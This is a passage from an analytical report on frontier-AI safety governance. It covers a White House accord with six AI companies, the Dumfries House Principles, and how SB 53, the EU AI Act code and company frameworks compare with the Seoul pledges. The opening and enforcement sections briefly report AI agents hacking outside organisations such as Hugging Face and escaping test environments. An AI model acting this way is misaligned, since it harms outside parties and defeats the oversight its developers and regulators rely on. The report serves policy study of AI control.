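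No summit prompted the accord. During the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which their models got into outside systems or went beyond their test environments. Duball traces the new push for safety to one of these cases, in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

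The signatories agreed to four layers of control, and in December they set dates for each.

| Layer agreed in September | Date added in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
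| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, so that the people who take a risk are not the only ones checking it. Most of the companies' safety frameworks scored badly on governance. The Seoul text covers governance only in general terms, so the accord is more demanding on this subject.

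It is less demanding on the most important subject, because its four layers include no thresholds and no condition that would require a company to halt. If an auditor found that a model could break out of its test environment, the board committee would have to make sure the company dealt with the problem, but the company could keep training the model in the meantime.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that five days later Trump chose the commission's chairman to co-lead a new task force. The appointment might come to matter because the commission can already act against companies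 that mislead consumers about their own conduct, but the accord itself creates no legal duties.

Supporters and critics both treated the joint commitment as incomplete. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", and the signatories accepted in the text that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed with the whole approach, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks, since the public suffers the consequences when a company gets it wrong.

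### Adding the dates

The government followed up faster than any summit host has. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, had adopted its charter by mid-October. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, its leaders met the six companies and agreed on the deadlines. xAI now appears on the list as SpaceX, its parent company.

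The first deadlines were 28 days away, whereas companies had 265 days between Seoul and Paris. A company can hire an auditor in four weeks if it has already been looking for one, but it will struggle if it starts from scratch over Christmas. Either the companies had already started work or they expected to satisfy the wording without doing much.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement that each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January. A company whose committee never meets could therefore say that it had aimed to. The internal team now has to "monitor model safety", whereas in September its job was to check other people's controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have had safety teams for years and could point to those.

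The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", a term nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting.

The promise to hire an external auditor is the best of the five. It specifies an action and a date, and it goes beyond what most of these companies were doing, since Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of safety frameworks at the start of the year. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first report two years later. Outsiders may not learn of the contract, because the companies have promised to announce only the roadmap.

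This promise would be easy to improve. A journalist could check all of it if each company named its auditor, gave a date for the first report and agreed to publish a summary.

Reports differ on whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems right because the accord has no legal force.

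Even so, the companies have stronger reasons to comply than they had before the Paris summit, because the same administration can hold up their new models, as it did Anthropic's in June. A company that wants the government's goodwill for its next release will not want to be the only one of the six without an auditor. If all six hire auditors on time, the reason may be fear of the government more than the deadline.

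The accord still offers an unusually direct test of the effect of a deadline, because the same companies held the same promises first without dates and then with them. If they announce their auditors in the last days of December, the pattern will resemble the week before Paris. A contract signed before 3 December would suggest that the company needed no deadline. The test will be weak, because the undated period was short and hiring takes time in any case. But the decision to add dates suggests that officials did not expect companies to keep the promises without them, unless the officials had planned from the start to set dates later.

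### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting and then developed ten principles in confidential talks with participants, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). The foundation published the principles on 4 December, the day of a royal reception at Buckingham Palace.

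Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten rules. They include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Under others, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and humans should be accountable "where stakes are ultimate".

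None of these principles specifies an action or a trigger. A company could call itself prudent whether it delayed a model or released it early. Under the definitions used for the other pledges, the principles are cosmetic, and no one can check whether a company has kept them.

It isn't clear which companies have agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) thanks participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon for contributing, but lists no signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, says several of these companies signed. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said "we welcome" the principles, but a company can welcome principles without agreeing to follow them.

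Thesis9, drawing on Politico's reporting, says each principle comes with "practical implications". One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about their health, education, security or treatment by the courts. Anyone could check whether such an appeal exists, but a hospital or a court would have to provide it, and the company that built the model usually has no say in that.

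Ditchley says it wanted to offer values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation, so it would be unfair to treat the principles as a failed version of the Seoul pledge. Thesis9 expects campaigners and journalists to quote the principles to companies that act against them. That could embarrass a company that designed a product to manipulate children, for example, because the principles specifically include protecting children. They would be much less useful in an argument about whether a model was too dangerous to release.

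Under the principles, developers must address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Paris organisers had pushed that subject aside. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens. He pointed to recent cyberattacks and to warnings that AI could soon undermine encryption.

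### The next meetings

The next summit in the series opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027, almost five months after the last White House date. By then the six companies should have auditors, internal standards and board committees that have met at least once. The Swiss hosts, whose priorities include safe use, could ask each company to name its auditor and bring the first findings. The Paris organisers left out this kind of follow-up.

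If the hosts want a new commitment from companies, there is already less time to meet it than there was before Paris. Companies that made a promise in early December, due at Geneva, would have about 200 days to keep it. That is enough time to write a document, since Naver produced its framework in three months or less, but probably too little to build a new testing programme and have outsiders examine it.

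Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. Governments, rather than companies, would make the commitments. According to Thesis9, Burnham has also warned that waiting until the summit would be too slow.

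## Legal deadlines compared with summit deadlines

No frontier AI company seems to have published its first safety framework because a law required one. The companies that the new laws most clearly cover already had frameworks, and the Seoul signatories that never met the Paris deadline still have none. The laws matter more once a company has published a framework. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and the European Union can demand information, test a model or restrict its sale. Neither had announced a fine by early December 2026.

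### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

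The company must review the framework at least once a year. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model. The Seoul text set no such date. A delay like Google's in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law today.

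The biggest difference from the Seoul commitments is that companies are legally required to keep their promises. Each company still writes its own, but it can now be fined up to $1 million per violation, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The requirement also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break.

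The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* set no deadline for signing the code but asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025. The drafters had planned to finish in May but published the code on 10 July, so companies had only three weeks to decide whether to sign by then.

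Signatories with the most advanced models must keep a safety framework with measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also have outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified assessors, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They send the framework to the Commission's AI Office, but the code requires them to publish at most a summary, and only if that would help deal with the risks.

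New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to meet its deadline yet. It requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

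### What companies published around the legal dates

The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that archives the twelve companies' frameworks and related documents.

| Date | Company | Document | Days from nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | First final framework | 18 after EU duties began |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 13 before SB 53 |
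| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 2 before SB 53 |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Revised framework | 31–58 after SB 53 |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 96 after SB 53 |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 66 before EU enforcement |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Revised framework | 33 before EU enforcement |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver | Version 2.0 | 26 before EU enforcement |
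| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 | 9 before EU enforcement |

xAI provides the best evidence that a legal date can work where a voluntary one fails. It missed its own deadline for its first framework, but published the next version just before SB 53 took effect. Revising a framework is easier than writing one, though, so the comparison slightly flatters the law.

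The other cases are weaker. Meta released its framework with a new model. Naver is based in South Korea, whose own AI law took effect in January 2026. Microsoft's revision may have come out just before the New Delhi summit, but Microsoft cites "regulatory obligations" for one of the changes in its changelog.

| Deadline | What was due | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | A public framework | 9 of the first 16 signatories |
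| EU request, 1 August 2025 | A signature on the code | 9 of the 20 Seoul signatories have signed |
| SB 53, 1 January 2026 | A public framework that covers the law's list of subjects | All five of the likeliest companies had a framework |
| EU enforcement, 2 August 2026 | Mainly documents for the regulator | Impossible to check |

The Paris count could be one higher or lower, because Zhu dates Cohere's framework to the summit's second day and xAI's first draft to its opening day.

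The share of covered companies that met the Californian deadline is uncertain, because it isn't settled which companies the law covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, still treats this as a choice for the state to make. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the most likely to be covered. All five had a public framework on the day of the deadline, compared with 56 per cent for the Paris deadline. But all five already had one before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, so this can't be credited to the law. Having a framework also doesn't show that it covered everything the law lists.

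Other differences make the two rates hard to compare. The Seoul pledge covered small and declining companies as well as very large ones with large legal departments. It also came first, so any company that needed only a little pressure had already published by the time the laws came in. By 2026 the models were much more capable, and some had broken into outside systems, which gave their developers other reasons to revise their policies.

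The eight signatories without a framework are a better test of the law's effect. No law has visibly led any of them to adopt one, since Zhu still counted only twelve companies with frameworks in September 2026. Mistral and IBM come closest, because the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists both as signatories of the code. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a framework that the public can't see. The other six have not signed the code. They can't claim that writing a framework is too difficult, because in November 2025 METR (2025) published a template that marks which parts of a framework come from the EU code and which from SB 53.

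Many of the larger companies signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that 26 companies had signed by 1 August. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricts innovation, but the AI Act's duties still apply to Meta. A company that refused to sign the Seoul pledge, by contrast, had no obligations under it.

### What the laws changed in the texts

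The laws seem to have led companies to add some thresholds. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address manipulation, among other risks, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic added early risk levels for harmful manipulation to its compliance framework. A few months earlier, METR had found no such threshold in the company's main policy. Google DeepMind had added a manipulation threshold two months after the EU published the code.

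Elsewhere, legal language replaced a more specific commitment. xAI's December 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on the published MASK test. That threshold was lenient, but anyone could run the test. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which is close to the wording of the EU code and includes nothing outsiders can measure.

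Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve, and its changelog cites regulation as the reason for this change. SB 53 and the EU code both call for a yearly review, so the legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to weaken a stricter voluntary promise.

The laws differ most on whether a company must ever halt. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it weighs its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but never requires it to stop. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) allows signatories to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own criteria, as at Seoul, but a regulator can now question them. Anthropic and Google both signed the code, so they may have a duty to the AI Office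 to halt development that their public frameworks no longer promise to halt.

SB 53 did not stop Meta from loosening its own condition. According to the changelog of its April 2026 framework, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This supports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Meta weakened its promise, at least for releases. The change is smaller than those phrases suggest, because the old framework also required Meta to reduce the risk, and the new one still forbids release without strong evidence that the safeguards work. Meta announced the change and added 57 commitments in the same revision.

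Zhu also tested whether companies describe their changes more fully now that California requires a justification. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked every material change against the company's account of what it had changed. In the eight revisions that came with an account, 64 per cent of the changes were at least partly "silent". For about half of these, the company named the general subject without saying what had changed or in which direction, and for the rest it did not mention the subject at all.

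| Measure | Revisions before 1 January 2026 | Revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that the company's account did not fully identify | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 78% | 72% |

The first row compares only three revisions before the law with five after, too few to show that SB 53 made disclosure worse. One of the five later revisions is from Naver, which SB 53 probably doesn't cover, but excluding it doesn't change the figure. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The safest reading is that the duty has not clearly improved disclosure.

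Zhu explains that a company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. For example, Anthropic wrote at length about why it had loosened its promise to pause, but never mentioned that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. This would take little effort, since a company already knows what it edited.

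xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counts 44 material changes. That is hard to square with the duty to publish a justification within 30 days. However, SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, and Zhu's definition applies to single commitments while the law's applies to the whole framework. The attorney general would have to decide whether to bring a case.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents, a well-known safety policy and a separate framework for regulators. If only the framework for regulators has legal force, a company could break its safety policy without risking a penalty. Anthropic has also removed the first three versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so readers can see the list of changes but can't check it against the earlier versions.

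### Enforcement so far

The EU has moved fairly quickly. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of the riskiest models received extra questions about their safety duties.

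The first hard case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation that raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

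The EU probably won't issue a fine soon. Its procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*), and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. Without that capacity, the regulator faces much the same problem as the outsiders who tried to check the Seoul pledge.

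California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the narrower law a mistake. The state's first summary of reported incidents isn't due until 2027, so the public can't yet tell how well the reporting works.

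### Whether the pledges prepared the laws

Most of the Seoul text reappears in the laws.

| Seoul clause | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Describe assessments, including for internal use | Required, with outside evaluators where available |
| II. Set thresholds | Describe them | Required, and they must be measurable |
| III. Choose safeguards and protect weights | Describe both | Required |
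| IV. Halt if risks stay too high | No duty to halt | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| V. Keep improving | Review every year | Review every year |
| VI. Assign responsibility inside the company | Describe it | Required |
| VII. Report publicly | Required, with redactions | Mainly to the regulator |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Describe it | Required, mainly to the regulator |

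The California law's resemblance to the Seoul text doesn't prove that it was based on that text, because the Seoul text itself drew on frameworks that Anthropic and others had already written. But California's legislators did acknowledge that they were building on voluntary commitments. In a finding quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), they wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. They added that reporting had to become mandatory because some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient.

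Newsom convened a group of experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The report pointed to the safety frameworks that many companies had published but found much of the companies' transparency performative, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Wiener then rewrote his bill around the group's recommendations, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

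The Seoul pledge probably helped legislators by making frameworks common. Requiring a document that most large developers already publish is easier than inventing one, and legislators could see from the weak examples what a law needed to fix.

In Europe, the link comes partly from the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, who had said the Seoul pledge would need regulation to accompany it, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. Campos, whose organisation helped write G42's framework for the Paris deadline, says the code has largely improved on the organisation's research into frameworks.

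### Whether the pledges delayed the laws

The opposing claim is that pledges let governments put off legislation, because a minister who can point to a promise has less need for a law. Britain fits this claim best, because its technology ministry pointed to the Seoul agreements when asked about mandatory commitments. This shows that the government used the pledge as an answer, but not that it would otherwise have passed a law.

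Newsom's main stated objection to California's SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, not that companies had already promised enough. The timing still looks suspicious here too, since he vetoed that bill in September 2024, four months after Seoul, and signed SB 53, a narrower and weaker one, a year later. But companies would have lobbied with or without a summit, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

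The EU is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the Seoul commitments delayed legislation. Its governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced the commitments. The EU later postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

The evidence that the pledges prepared the way for the laws is stronger than the evidence that the pledges delayed them. The pledges may also have made California's SB 53 less ambitious. The law relies mainly on the companies' own frameworks, so a company that writes a weak framework has a weak legal duty.
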